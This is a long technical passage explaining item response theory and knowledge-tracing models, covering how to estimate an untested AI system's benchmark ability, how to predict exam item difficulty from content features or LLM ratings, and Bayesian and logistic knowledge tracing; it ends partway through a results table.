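# Estimating the ability of an untested AI system with item response and knowledge-tracing models

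## What an item response model can say about an untested system

Item response theory is a branch of statistics that turns right and wrong answers on a test into measurements. An item response model assigns each test-taker a number for ability and each question one or more numbers, most importantly its difficulty. It uses these to calculate the chance that a particular test-taker answers a particular question correctly. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest such model in 1960, and international school surveys such as PISA now use related models to report their results. In recent years researchers have fitted the same models to AI systems, using benchmark tasks as the questions. A related field, knowledge tracing, predicts a learner's next answer from their earlier ones, allowing for learning between answers.

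Both kinds of model can use properties of a question, such as its wording or the skills it needs, to make predictions about it before anyone has answered it. This does not mean that they can do the same for a test-taker nobody has tested.

Suppose a developer releases a language model, and someone wants to estimate its score on SWE-bench Verified before paying to run the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects and results for 134 systems, but none for the new model.

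The existing results form a response matrix, a table with one row per system and one column per item (a single question or task). A cell holds 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, or is empty if there is no result. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, counts 69 benchmarks with such tables, including MMLU-Pro, with 48 models and 12,257 multiple-choice questions. In the table for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time, 11% of the cells are empty because older models attempted only the earlier problems. Today's release adds a row in which every cell is empty.

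On agentic benchmarks like SWE-bench, each row represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts and memory. The ability estimate for that row therefore depends partly on the scaffold. The same model in a different scaffold is a different system, which may be untested.

### The Rasch model and the logit scale

In the Rasch model the chance of a correct answer is

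P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance of success depends only on the difference between θ and b, and an item's difficulty is the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of success. For an item at b = 0, a system with θ = −1 has a 27% chance of success, a system with θ = 0 has 50%, and a system with θ = +1 has 73%.

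Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Each extra logit of ability multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.72. If a system has an even chance of success on an item, one extra logit raises that chance to 73%, two to 88% and three to 95%, so the same gain in ability adds less when the item is already easy for the system.

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any predicted chance, so whoever fits the model has to choose where to put zero. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, an earlier version of the same textbook, the usual choice for AI benchmarks is the average ability of the systems in the table. A θ of 1.2 then means 1.2 logits above that average, so an untested system's estimated ability is relative to the systems that other people happened to test.

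### What discrimination and guessing add

The Rasch model lets items differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination a as well, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)).

An item with high discrimination separates systems with ability just below its difficulty from those just above it, while an item with low discrimination barely separates them. Low discrimination sometimes results from a wrong label. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found wrong labels on many low-discrimination items in AI benchmarks.

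The three-parameter model adds a floor c for guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

The floor is the chance that a test-taker gets an item right even when it is "much too difficult for their ability level" (*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, 2025). With four answer options, the floor should be near 0.25. The table gives the chance of success on an item at b = 0 under each model.

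| Model | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rasch | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Two-parameter, a = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Two-parameter, a = 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Three-parameter, a = 1, c = 0.25 | 45% | 62.5% | 80% |

With a guessing floor, b is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is halfway between the floor and 100%. In the last row that chance is 62.5%, rather than the 50% it would be without a floor.

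All three models make the strong assumption that a system with a higher θ has a higher predicted chance of answering each item correctly. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes this for the two-parameter version. The assumption rules out a system that is better than another at algebra but worse at history. Richer models allow for such a system, but they require estimating more numbers per system, and there is no data for estimating even one for an untested system.

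### Calibration and scoring

Using an item response model takes two steps, and the trouble with untested systems lies entirely in the second.

The first is calibration, in which the analyst estimates the item parameters from the answers of a reference population, here the systems already tested. The model assumes local independence, meaning that once θ is fixed, success on one item carries no further information about success on another. Several questions about the same reading passage can break this assumption. Under local independence, the probability of the whole table of answers is a product with one factor per filled cell, and the analyst searches for the values of θ and the item parameters that make this product largest. The search raises a system's θ if the system gets more items right than the current values predict, and raises an item's b if more systems fail the item than predicted.

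*Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, describes the method that most modern testing uses to calibrate items. The method treats abilities as draws from a population with a distribution f(θ), often a normal curve, and estimates f together with the item parameters, such as difficulty. The estimated f describes how ability varies across the reference population, and it is the only basis for estimating the ability of a system that has not answered any items.

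In the second step, scoring, the analyst holds the item parameters fixed and estimates θ from one system's answers using the likelihood, L(θ). The likelihood is the product of one factor per item: P(correct) if the system got the item right, and 1 − P(correct) if it got the item wrong. Multiplying L(θ) by f(θ) and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, which is the distribution of θ given both the answers and the population.

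Hofmann and colleagues calibrated two-parameter item response models on the published results of 102 language models, fitting each of six benchmarks separately. They excluded the six language models they wanted to study, along with close relatives, from the calibration. They then held the item parameters fixed and estimated the ability of those six models at various points in their training from their answers. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) includes a simpler version as a baseline, which estimates Rasch difficulties from the stored answers of reference models and then estimates the target model's ability from its answers to a subset of the questions. Both methods estimate the ability of systems that were absent from the calibration, but only after those systems have answered some questions.

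A system's ability can be estimated from any subset of the items. Under the Rasch model, the ratio of two systems' odds of success on the same item is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which doesn't depend on the item's difficulty. Suppose one lab runs a system on items at b = −1 and it gets 73% correct, while another lab runs the same system on items at b = +1 and it gets 27%. The raw scores look like those of two different systems, but both give θ = 0.

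This property makes item banks and short tests possible, but it holds only if the model fits. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, gives an example of poor fit. If a system is strong at mathematics and weak at coding, its estimated ability depends on how much of each the subset contains, and adjusting the item difficulties can't fix that. The chapter also notes that fit is easier to check for AI than for people. People remember a question they have seen before, but an analyst can put the same question to a language model hundreds of times, with some randomness in its output, and measure the chance of success directly. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they estimated a single ability across all six of their benchmarks than when they estimated one per benchmark, so an ability estimate is best interpreted as applying only to the benchmark it came from.

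### New items, new systems, and both

A cold start is an estimate for an item or a test-taker with no recorded answers. The term covers three situations, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

In the first case, a system that has already been tested faces a new item. Researchers can estimate θ from the system's earlier answers and can try to predict b from the item's content. *Beyond Scores* (2026) studies this case with 41 language models and three sets of mathematics questions. It estimates a profile of abilities for each model from the model's answers to some questions, then predicts its answers to others using a table of the abilities each question requires. In six of the nine set-ups, the new questions come from a different benchmark. The predictions beat the baselines in all nine, but all 41 models already had a record of answers.

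In the second case, the system is new but the items have already been calibrated, as in the SWE-bench example above. Item features add nothing because the 500 difficulties have already been estimated, but the system's ability, θ, is still unknown.

In the third case, both the system and the items are new, as when a developer runs a model released this week on a benchmark released this week. Item features can supply a rough estimate of each item's difficulty, b, but the system's ability, θ, is still unknown.

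Wilson and De Boeck, in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, describe four models that differ in whether they use outside information about the persons, the items, both, or neither. Properties of items go into the difficulty and properties of persons go into the ability, so one kind of information can't substitute for the other.

### Why item features leave ability undetermined

If two untested systems are released on the same day and one is much stronger than the other, their expected scores on the same 500 problems will differ. But the text, required skills and difficulties of the problems are the same for both systems. A forecast that uses only those features must therefore be identical for both, and wrong for at least one of them.

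The likelihood L(θ) is a product with one factor per answered item. If the system has answered no items, the product is empty and equals 1 for every θ. The posterior is proportional to L(θ) × f(θ), so it is the same as the prior, f(θ). Item difficulties, and any features used to predict them, enter only through the factors of L(θ), so even perfect item features can't change the posterior. Maximising the likelihood without a prior gives no estimate at all, because every value of θ has the same likelihood.

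Item features change the predicted score for a given θ. If abilities in a reference population follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the middle 95% of the population has θ between −1.96 and +1.96. On a benchmark whose items all have difficulty b = 0, the corresponding range of expected scores for an untested system from that population is 12% to 88%. If a careful study of the items shows that their difficulty is actually b = 1, the range becomes 5% to 72%. The new forecast is better centred, but its range is still 67 percentage points wide, and the analyst has learned nothing more about the system itself.

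A problem's features can help predict how a new system will do on it when they are combined with facts about that system. For example, if a problem requires the programming language Rust, it helps to know that the developer trained the new model heavily on Rust. Without that fact about the model, the Rust label is the same for every system.

So information about θ has to come from elsewhere. There are three possible sources.

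One starting point is the population prior, the f(θ) that calibration produced. Using it means assuming that the new system is a typical member of the reference population. This is often reasonable for a school exam, because next year's pupils are much like this year's, but it is less reasonable for AI. As *AI Measurement Science* observes, the population of AI models is whatever researchers chose to evaluate, and newer models tend to be more capable than those already evaluated, which would make the centre of the prior too low for a new system.

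Facts about the system can sharpen the prior. The standard tool is latent regression, in which ability follows a normal curve whose mean depends on known facts about the test-taker. Chen and colleagues write it as θ ~ N(x′β, 1), where x lists the facts and β gives the weight of each. For an AI system, x might hold its size and release date. If the system has answered no items, the posterior is still the prior, now centred on the expected ability of similar systems. The regression doesn't show how far this particular system lies from that mean. Surveys such as PISA use latent regression to estimate how ability is distributed in whole groups of pupils.

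The system's first few answers are the only source that involves its own behaviour on the test. If we start from the same normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system gets one item right at b = 0, the posterior mean of θ moves from 0 to about 0.41. The same correct answer on an item at b = 2 would move it to about 0.74. Item features can therefore affect the ability estimate, but only after the system has answered at least one item, because the difficulty predicted from them determines how much an answer counts.

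### What AUC measures

Studies of these models usually judge their predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen solved item had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failed item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If a system solves two items with predicted chances of 0.9 and 0.4 and fails two with predicted chances of 0.6 and 0.2, the solved item has the higher prediction in three of the four solved-failed pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

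AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it is a poor test of an ability estimate. Under the Rasch model, lowering the estimate of θ by two logits lowers every prediction for that system without changing their order. In the example, the four chances would fall to about 0.55, 0.08, 0.17 and 0.03. The predicted number of correct answers would drop from 2.1 to 0.8 (the true number is 2), but the AUC would still be 0.75. For a single system, accurate estimates of item difficulty can produce a high AUC even when the ability estimate is badly wrong.

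The textbook *AI Measurement Science* describes a procedure that predicts a system's abilities from 24 facts about it, including its scale, architecture and release time, and predicts item parameters from the text of the questions. It reports typical AUCs of 0.848 for systems held out of the training data, its most encouraging figure for untested systems, and 0.804 for held-out items. The textbook concludes that simple facts about a model predict its behaviour well. That may be true, but a predictor that gave every held-out system the same average ability could also score well above 0.5 by using only differences in item difficulty. The textbook gives no AUC for such a predictor, so the reported results don't show how much of the 0.848 comes from the 24 facts.

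## Predicting the difficulty of exam questions from their content

When nobody has answered an exam question, a test developer can try it out on people, ask experts how hard it is, or predict its difficulty from its content.

Field testing is the standard way to estimate the difficulty of new exam items. The developer mixes the items into a live exam, leaves them out of the scoring, and calibrates them from the answers. *Text-Based Approaches to Item Difficulty Modeling in Large-Scale Assessments* (Peters, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the alternatives, reports that this often takes several months and several thousand test-takers for a large assessment. The unscored items also make the exam longer. A developer can use a practice test instead, but *AutoIRT* (Sharpnack, Mulcaire and colleagues, 2024) notes that this exposes the items to the public and that people try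 less hard when the result doesn't count.

Expert ratings of difficulty need no test-takers, but they are unreliable. Peters and colleagues cite a study in which the correlation between expert judgement and measured difficulty was as low as 0.38. The remaining option is to predict difficulty from the content of the question.

### Fischer's linear logistic test model

In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer published the linear logistic test model, which treats an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of the mental operations the item requires:

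b = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … 

Each x records whether, or how many times, the item requires a particular operation. Each β is the difficulty that one use of that operation adds, and β₀ is the difficulty of an item that requires none of them. The chance of success is σ(θ − b), as in the Rasch model.

Suppose a fraction subtraction test involves two operations. Finding a common denominator has a weight of 0.8, borrowing from a whole number has a weight of 0.5, and the intercept β₀ is −0.4. An item that requires both operations has difficulty b = −0.4 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9. A person with ability θ = 0.5 has a σ(0.5 − 0.9) ≈ 0.40 chance of answering it correctly. The table gives that person's chances for all four combinations of operations.

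| Operations required | b | Chance of success at θ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −0.4 | 71% |
| Borrowing | 0.1 | 60% |
| Common denominator | 0.4 | 52% |
| Both | 0.9 | 40% |

The model uses the same weights for all items and all test-takers (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). Requiring a common denominator therefore divides every test-taker's odds of success on an item by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

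To fit the model, someone first marks which operations each item requires, in a table that researchers now call a Q-matrix. The analyst then looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, much as in ordinary calibration, but with far fewer numbers to estimate. A test of 100 fraction items has 100 difficulties under the Rasch model but only three parameters here. Every answer to every borrowing item helps to estimate the weight for borrowing, which makes that estimate more robust than a separate difficulty for each item, as *Predicting Performance During Tutoring with Models of Recent Performance* (2015) explains. Once the weights are known, the analyst can predict a new item's difficulty before anyone has answered it, by marking its operations and adding up their weights.

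*Bayesian item response models for citizen science ecological data* (2020) applies the same formula to people identifying species in photographs. The operations there are factors that affect a photograph's difficulty, such as the species and the site of the camera, rather than mental steps.

### A residual for each item

Fischer's model assumes that the features explain difficulty completely, so two items that require the same operations must be exactly equally hard. *When measurement meets machine learning* (Dunn, Skidmore and Rogers, 2026) describes this assumption as zero error in the prediction.

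Real items that require the same operations are rarely equally difficult. Two fraction problems might require the same two operations, but one uses halves and quarters while the other uses twelfths and eighteenths. If the second problem's true difficulty is 1.5, a person at θ = 0.5 has a 27% chance of answering it correctly, but the model predicts 40%. Collecting more answers wouldn't fix this error, because the model has no term for whatever makes that particular item harder.

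Later versions add one:

b = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε, where ε ~ N(0, τ²).

The residual ε is the part of an item's difficulty that its features don't explain, and τ is the typical size of that part. Models like this are among the explanatory item response models that Wilson and De Boeck describe. With a residual, the model can estimate and explain each item's difficulty at the same time.

For an item nobody has answered, the weighted sum is still the best guess, but it now has an error margin. In effect, the features give each item its own prior for difficulty, just as latent regression gives each test-taker a prior for ability. Once there are answers, the estimate moves away from the prior if the item turns out harder or easier than its features suggest.

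We can estimate roughly how many answers would improve a difficulty estimate as much as the features do. Under the Rasch model, an answer from a person of known ability adds about p(1 − p) to the precision of the estimate, where p is the person's chance of success and precision is 1 divided by the variance. This is at most 0.25, and about 0.2 if the item is moderately easy or hard for the person. Suppose the difficulties in an item bank have a variance of 1, so that the precision without features is also 1. Features that explain half the variance raise the precision to 2, as much as five answers at 0.2 each would. Features that explain 90% of it raise the precision to 10, as much as 45 answers would. So features that explain half the variance are very useful for an item with no answers, but quickly become less important once people start answering it.

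### From counted operations to text embeddings

Marking operations by hand takes an expert who knows how people solve the items. To handle thousands of items, researchers turned to features that software can extract, such as sentence length and word frequency. According to Peters and colleagues, Loukina and colleagues (2016) extracted more than 100 such features from items in English tests, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with measured difficulty.

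More recent work often adds text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model produces for a piece of text, with similar texts getting similar lists. An analyst can use these numbers in the weighted sum in place of the operations. This avoids having to decide in advance what makes an item hard, but it is difficult to say what the weight on any one number means.

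The most sustained effort of this kind is at Duolingo, whose online English test people use for university admissions. The test is adaptive, meaning it chooses items according to the current estimate of the test-taker's ability, and it needs a large item bank. To get good difficulty estimates from very few answers, McCarthy, Yancey and colleagues (2021), in *Jump-Starting Item Parameters for Adaptive Language Tests*, combined a linear model in Fischer's tradition with embeddings from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They report that the estimates improved rapidly with as few as 500 test-takers and about six answers per item, in a bank of about 4,000 items. Yancey, Runge and colleagues (2024), in *BERT-IRT*, added discrimination to the model and report that the new version cut item piloting by a factor of 10 without making the scores less reliable.

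Sharpnack and colleagues then measured how well models predict performance as answers to a new item come in. They used practice-test data from April to June 2024, set aside half of the items as new, and compared three models: one with no features, BERT-IRT, and their own AutoIRT, which replaces the weighted sum with an automatically chosen combination of decision-tree models. They compared the share of people who got each item right with the share the model predicted, using later answers to all the items, old and new. The table gives the correlation between these two shares for one item type, in which the test-taker completes a partly hidden word in a sentence.

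| Answers per new item used in fitting | No features | BERT-IRT | AutoIRT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The correlation in the first row is 0.68, even though the model has no features or answers for the new items, because the test data also include old items, for which it had many answers. The adaptive design can also raise the correlation. Which items a person sees depends on their ability, so the estimated abilities of the people who saw an item carry some information about its success rate, even if the model treats all items as equally hard. Features raise the correlation only from 0.68 to 0.78, and the 0.78 doesn't measure how well content predicts difficulty for new items only. The model predicts better with twenty answers and no features than with the best features and no answers.

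The accuracy of these predictions depends heavily on the number of training items, because each item provides only one example of how features relate to difficulty, even if a thousand people answer it. In a simulation with 10,000 test sessions, Sharpnack and colleagues increased the item bank from 400 to 1,600 items, and the correlation for unanswered items rose from 0.58 to 0.83.

Duolingo's current calibration software again uses the explanatory model with a residual. In *A Scalable Parametric Item Calibration Engine (SPICE) for Explanatory IRT*, Nydick, Liao and Lockwood (2026) model each item's parameters as a linear regression on its features plus a normally distributed residual, and update the parameters as answers arrive. They apply the same equation to people, using facts about each person instead of item features. The equation is old, and their contribution is mainly software that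 can fit it to tens of millions of answers. When this software is used with *S2A3* (2026), the system that selects items and scores the test, the features include word frequency, embeddings, and a word's level on the CEFR, the European scale of language proficiency.

### Learning difficulty from features alone

Sharpnack and Lo (2026), in *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, studied the case where no one has answered a new item yet. They used 585 items from the Duolingo practice test in which the test-taker completes a word such as "inter____" in a sentence, and 3,326 in which the test-taker decides whether a word is real or invented.

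Their model feeds an item's features through a small neural network, which condenses them into six numbers. Weighted sums of these give the item's difficulty and the logarithm of its discrimination. Word-completion items have 15 features, including the word's length, how common it is in different kinds of English, and how strongly the visible letters point to it.

Fitting the network poses a circular problem. It takes known abilities to learn which items are hard, and known difficulties to estimate abilities. Monte Carlo expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around this by alternating between the two:

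1. Give each test-taker a rough starting ability, such as the log-odds of the share of items they got right.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and adjust the network so that the difficulties and discriminations it produces make the recorded answers as probable as possible.
3. Hold the network fixed and work out each test-taker's posterior distribution of ability at 60 points between −3 and 3, starting from a standard normal prior.
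4. Draw one ability at random from each posterior, go back to step 2, and repeat the cycle 30 times.

Drawing each ability at random, instead of using the most probable value, stops the network from treating uncertain abilities as exact. After the last cycle, the network can predict the parameters of any new item from its features.

To test this, Sharpnack and Lo held out a fifth of the items entirely. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. The results for the word-completion items were as follows.

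| Information about the new item | Log-loss |
| --- | --- |
| 15 features | 0.431 |
| 15 features and BERT embeddings | 0.478 |
| None (same parameters for every item) | 0.482 |
| BERT embeddings only | 0.539 |

The third row comes from a failed training run in which the network produced identical parameters for every item, so it serves as a baseline that ignores item content. The 15 features clearly beat this baseline, but the embeddings alone did worse than it. Sharpnack and Lo attribute this to overfitting: with only 468 training items and a long list of numbers for each, the model memorised the training items and failed on new ones. They think a much larger item bank might make the embeddings worthwhile.

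The features helped less on the real-or-invented words. The best networks reached a log-loss of 0.506, compared with 0.521 for a network that gave every word the same parameters.

A network with no non-linear step, which amounts to a weighted sum of the 15 features like Fischer's, did as well on word completion as any of the more complicated networks. It was slightly worse on the real-or-invented words, at 0.510.

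Only the items were new in this experiment, since steps 1 and 3 both use each test-taker's own answers.

### How much of difficulty content explains

Vocabulary items are probably a favourable case, because word frequency is easy to measure and obviously relevant. A broader review by Peters and colleagues covers 46 studies from 37 articles published up to May 2025, all of which compared predictions with difficulty measured from human answers. Half of the studies concern language tests, a third concern medical exams, and only four concern mathematics.

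| Measure of accuracy | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained (R²) | 13 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with measured difficulty | 17 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Typical error in Rasch difficulty, in logits | 8 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.30 |

The mean R² is 0.478, so on average about half of the variance in difficulty is unexplained. But the median correlation is 0.55, which gives 0.30 when squared and would leave 70% unexplained. Both figures are based on the best result from each study, and the studies usually tried several models, so a developer who picks one model in advance should expect somewhat worse results. The averages are only a rough guide because the exams and the measures of difficulty vary so much between studies.

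Features that explain only about half of the variance in difficulty predict single items imprecisely. Suppose again that difficulties have a variance of 1 and that the features explain 48% of it, which makes τ about 0.72. If the features predict b = 0.9, the true difficulty lies between about −0.5 and 2.3 with 95% probability. Over that range, the chance of success for our test-taker at θ = 0.5 varies from 73% to 14%. The average difficulty of 100 new items can be predicted much more precisely, with a typical error of about 0.07, because independent errors largely cancel.

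Razavi and Powers obtained the highest correlation in the review, 0.87, on mathematics and reading tests for primary-school pupils. They had GPT-4o rate each item on properties such as how demanding the skill was and how plausible the wrong options were, then trained decision-tree models to predict difficulty from the ratings. This is close to Fischer's approach, but a language model replaces the expert who marks the operations.

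Results are weaker where there are few items to train on. In a 2024 competition, entrants predicted the difficulty of questions from the US medical licensing exam, with 466 for training and 201 for testing. One team's linear regression had a typical error of 0.302 with a small set of linguistic features and 0.614 with 768 embedding values. Sharpnack and Lo found the same pattern two years later. But Li, Jiao and colleagues, in *Item Difficulty Modeling Using Fine-Tuned Small and Large Language Models*, later beat the competition's winner by fine-tuning BERT and a similar language model on the task, with extra artificial training examples. Peters and colleagues suggest about 1,000 training items as a reasonable minimum.

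### Asking a language model directly

All of these methods need calibrated items to learn from. A developer who has none might ask a language model how hard each question is. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) tested this in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, using the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They collected 1,031 multiple-choice questions from 2017 to 2022, converted the official difficulties to a scale from 1 to 10, and asked ten language models to rate each question on that scale. They tried eight kinds of prompt, some of which included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

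The models had some ability to rank the questions by difficulty. With each model's best prompt, the rank correlation with official difficulty ranged from 0.10 for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, to 0.37 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models were much worse at estimating the actual difficulty. Llama 3.2 had the lowest typical error, at 1.40 points, but assigning every question the exam's average difficulty gives an error of only 1.19. Llama 3.2's squared error was 38% higher than that of this constant guess, so the raw ratings explained none of the variance.

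Part of the problem is that every model rated the questions as too easy on average, by about 3 points for OpenAI's o3, 1.8 for GPT-4o and roughly 1 for the others. A developer with some calibrated questions can correct this by adding a constant to every rating. Averaged over prompts, the correction roughly halved o3's error, from 3.5 to 1.8, but no model got below 1.57. The corrected ratings were still too spread out given how weakly they correlated with difficulty. Even with ideal rescaling, Gemini's 0.37, if treated as an ordinary correlation, would account for 14% of the variance and reduce the error only from 1.19 to about 1.11.

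The study may understate how well models can judge difficulty. The models received diagrams and tables only as text descriptions, and in 56 of the 76 combinations of model and prompt, the error was significantly higher on questions with visuals. All ten models also date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may be better judges. But being better at solving the questions wouldn't guarantee that, since o3, a strong reasoning model, underestimated difficulty the most.

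Difficulty also depends on who is taking the test. Brant and colleagues told four of the models which country the students came from, using seven countries in turn. The average ratings varied by only about a third of a point between countries, and the variation didn't consistently match real differences in attainment. Predictors trained on calibrated items are also limited, because their weights reflect what was hard for the people whose answers were used to calibrate the items, which may differ from what is hard for an AI system.

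## Knowledge-tracing models that predict answers from features

Fischer's linear logistic test model assumes that a person's ability doesn't change during the test, which is wrong for tutoring software, where students are supposed to improve as they practise. Knowledge-tracing models account for this improvement by combining the skills an item requires with a record of the student's earlier practice on those skills. Researchers usually call a skill a knowledge component, a term that also covers facts, concepts and principles.

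The older models belong to two families. Bayesian knowledge tracing infers whether a student has each skill, while logistic models add up weights for the skills and for the student's past attempts. Many newer models use neural networks instead.

### A hidden state for each skill

Corbett and Anderson published Bayesian knowledge tracing in 1994. It assumes that a student either has a skill or doesn't, and it keeps a running estimate L of the probability that the student has it. Abdelrahman, Wang and Nunes (2022), in *Knowledge Tracing*, a survey of the field, list four parameters for each skill:

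- L₀, the probability that a student has the skill before any practice
- T, the probability that a student who lacks the skill learns it at a given attempt
- S, the probability of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a student who has the skill
- G, the probability of a correct guess by a student who lacks it

The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G.

After each answer the model updates L in two steps. It first applies Bayes' theorem to get L*, the probability that the student had the skill when answering:

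- after a correct answer, L* = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G)
- after a wrong answer, L* = LS / (LS + (1 − L)(1 − G))

It then allows for learning, so that the new L is L* + (1 − L*)T.

Suppose L₀ = 0.4, T = 0.1, S = 0.1 and G = 0.2. The predicted chance of success on the first item is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%. If the student gets it right, L rises to 0.775 and the prediction for the next item is 74%. If the student gets it wrong, L falls to 0.17 and the prediction is 32%.

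The standard version ignores forgetting and handles only one skill per item. It also has no parameters for individual students, so everyone has the same L₀ and T. According to Abdelrahman and colleagues, this can make it underestimate above-average students and overestimate below-average ones. Several later versions give each student their own values, but they generally have to learn those values from the student's answers.

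### Counting attempts, successes and failures

The logistic family has no hidden state. Its models predict the log-odds of success directly, as a weighted sum. In the additive factors model, which Cen, Koedinger and Junker (2006), in *Learning Factors Analysis*, brought into research on tutoring systems, the prediction for student i is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θᵢ + Σₖ (βₖ + γₖNᵢₖ).

The sum runs over the skills k that the item requires. θᵢ is the student's proficiency, βₖ is the easiness of the skill, Nᵢₖ is the number of times the student has practised it, and γₖ is the gain from each practice. If every γₖ is zero, this is Fischer's model, except that βₖ measures easiness instead of difficulty.

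The survey by Abdelrahman and colleagues and *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) both include θᵢ in the model, but some restatements leave it out, including the version that Vie and Kashima tested, described below. N counts all attempts, right or wrong, so without θᵢ, two students who have practised a skill ten times get the same prediction, even if one was always right and the other always wrong.

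Performance factors analysis, which Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger published in 2009, counts successes and failures separately:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σₖ (βₖ + γₖWᵢₖ + δₖFᵢₖ).

Here W is the number of earlier successes on the skill and F is the number of earlier failures. The original version has no student term, since the two counts already distinguish strong students from weak ones. If γ equals δ for every skill, the model reduces to the additive factors model without θᵢ.

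Chi, Koedinger and colleagues (2011), in *Instructional Factors Analysis*, compared the two models on data from 64 students who used a physics tutor called Cordillera, each completing around 300 steps. They put a student term in both. Counting successes and failures separately cut the typical error of the predicted probabilities from 0.446 to 0.424. (Always predicting 50% would give 0.5.)

Cordillera sometimes told students the next step instead of asking for it, so Chi and colleagues also fitted a model with a third count for steps the student was told. For the definition of kinetic energy, each earlier success added 0.083 to the log-odds, each step the student was told added 0.032, and each failure subtracted 0.214. Failures probably lowered the prediction because students who fail a step are more likely to be weak at the skill, rather than because failing made them worse at physics. So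 the counts in these models measure how much a student has practised, but they are also evidence of how good the student already was.

### Knowledge Tracing Machines

Vie and Kashima (2018), in *Knowledge Tracing Machines*, showed that all the logistic models above are special cases of a more general one. It describes each attempt by a list of features x and predicts

ψ(p) = μ + Σₖ wₖxₖ + Σₖ﹤ₗ xₖxₗ⟨vₖ, vₗ⟩.

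The function ψ can be the log-odds, as in the other models, and μ is a constant. Each feature k has a weight wₖ and a vector vₖ of d numbers. The last sum covers all pairs of features, and ⟨vₖ, vₗ⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This term lets features interact, so a student can be unusually good at one skill without being good at everything. If d = 0, there are no vectors, and only the weighted sum is left.

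Vie and Kashima illustrate the features with two students, three items and three skills. Item 1 requires no skill, item 2 requires skills 1 and 2, and item 3 requires skills 2 and 3. Each attempt has 14 features: two that identify the student, three that identify the item, three for the skills it requires, and three each for earlier successes ("wins") and failures ("fails") on those skills.

| Attempt | Student | Item | Skills | Wins | Fails | Result |
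| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | Right |
| 2 | 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | Right |
| 4 | 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 2 0 | 0 1 0 | Wrong |
| 5 | 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 2 0 | 0 2 1 | Right |
| 6 | 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | Right |
| 7 | 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | Wrong |

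Student 2 makes the first five attempts. By the fourth, student 2 has succeeded twice and failed once on item 2, which requires skill 2, so the counters for skill 2 show two wins and one fail. Student 2 has the same record on skill 1, but item 3 doesn't require that skill, so the skill 1 counters are zero in this row.

The columns we include determine the model. With d = 0, the student and item columns give the Rasch model. The student's weight is the ability, and the item's weight is the negative of its difficulty. The skill, win and fail columns give performance factors analysis. Replacing wins and fails with a single count of attempts and adding the student columns gives the additive factors model. With d above zero, the student and item columns give an item response model with several abilities per student.

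Vie and Kashima tested these combinations on six datasets. Two come from online courses in which students could return to the same question: ASSISTments, a platform for school mathematics, and a computer science course at Berkeley. The other four are tests in which every student attempted each item once: Castor (computer science), TIMSS (mathematics), ECPE (English) and a set of fraction subtraction problems. Vie and Kashima therefore didn't use attempt counts for these four. The table gives the AUC of each model with d = 0.

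| Dataset | Students | Items | Additive factors, no student term | Performance factors | Rasch | Items, skills, wins and fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASSISTments | 4,217 | 26,688 | 0.616 | 0.685 | 0.691 | 0.759 |
| Berkeley | 1,730 | 234 | 0.675 | 0.684 | 0.753 | 0.775 |
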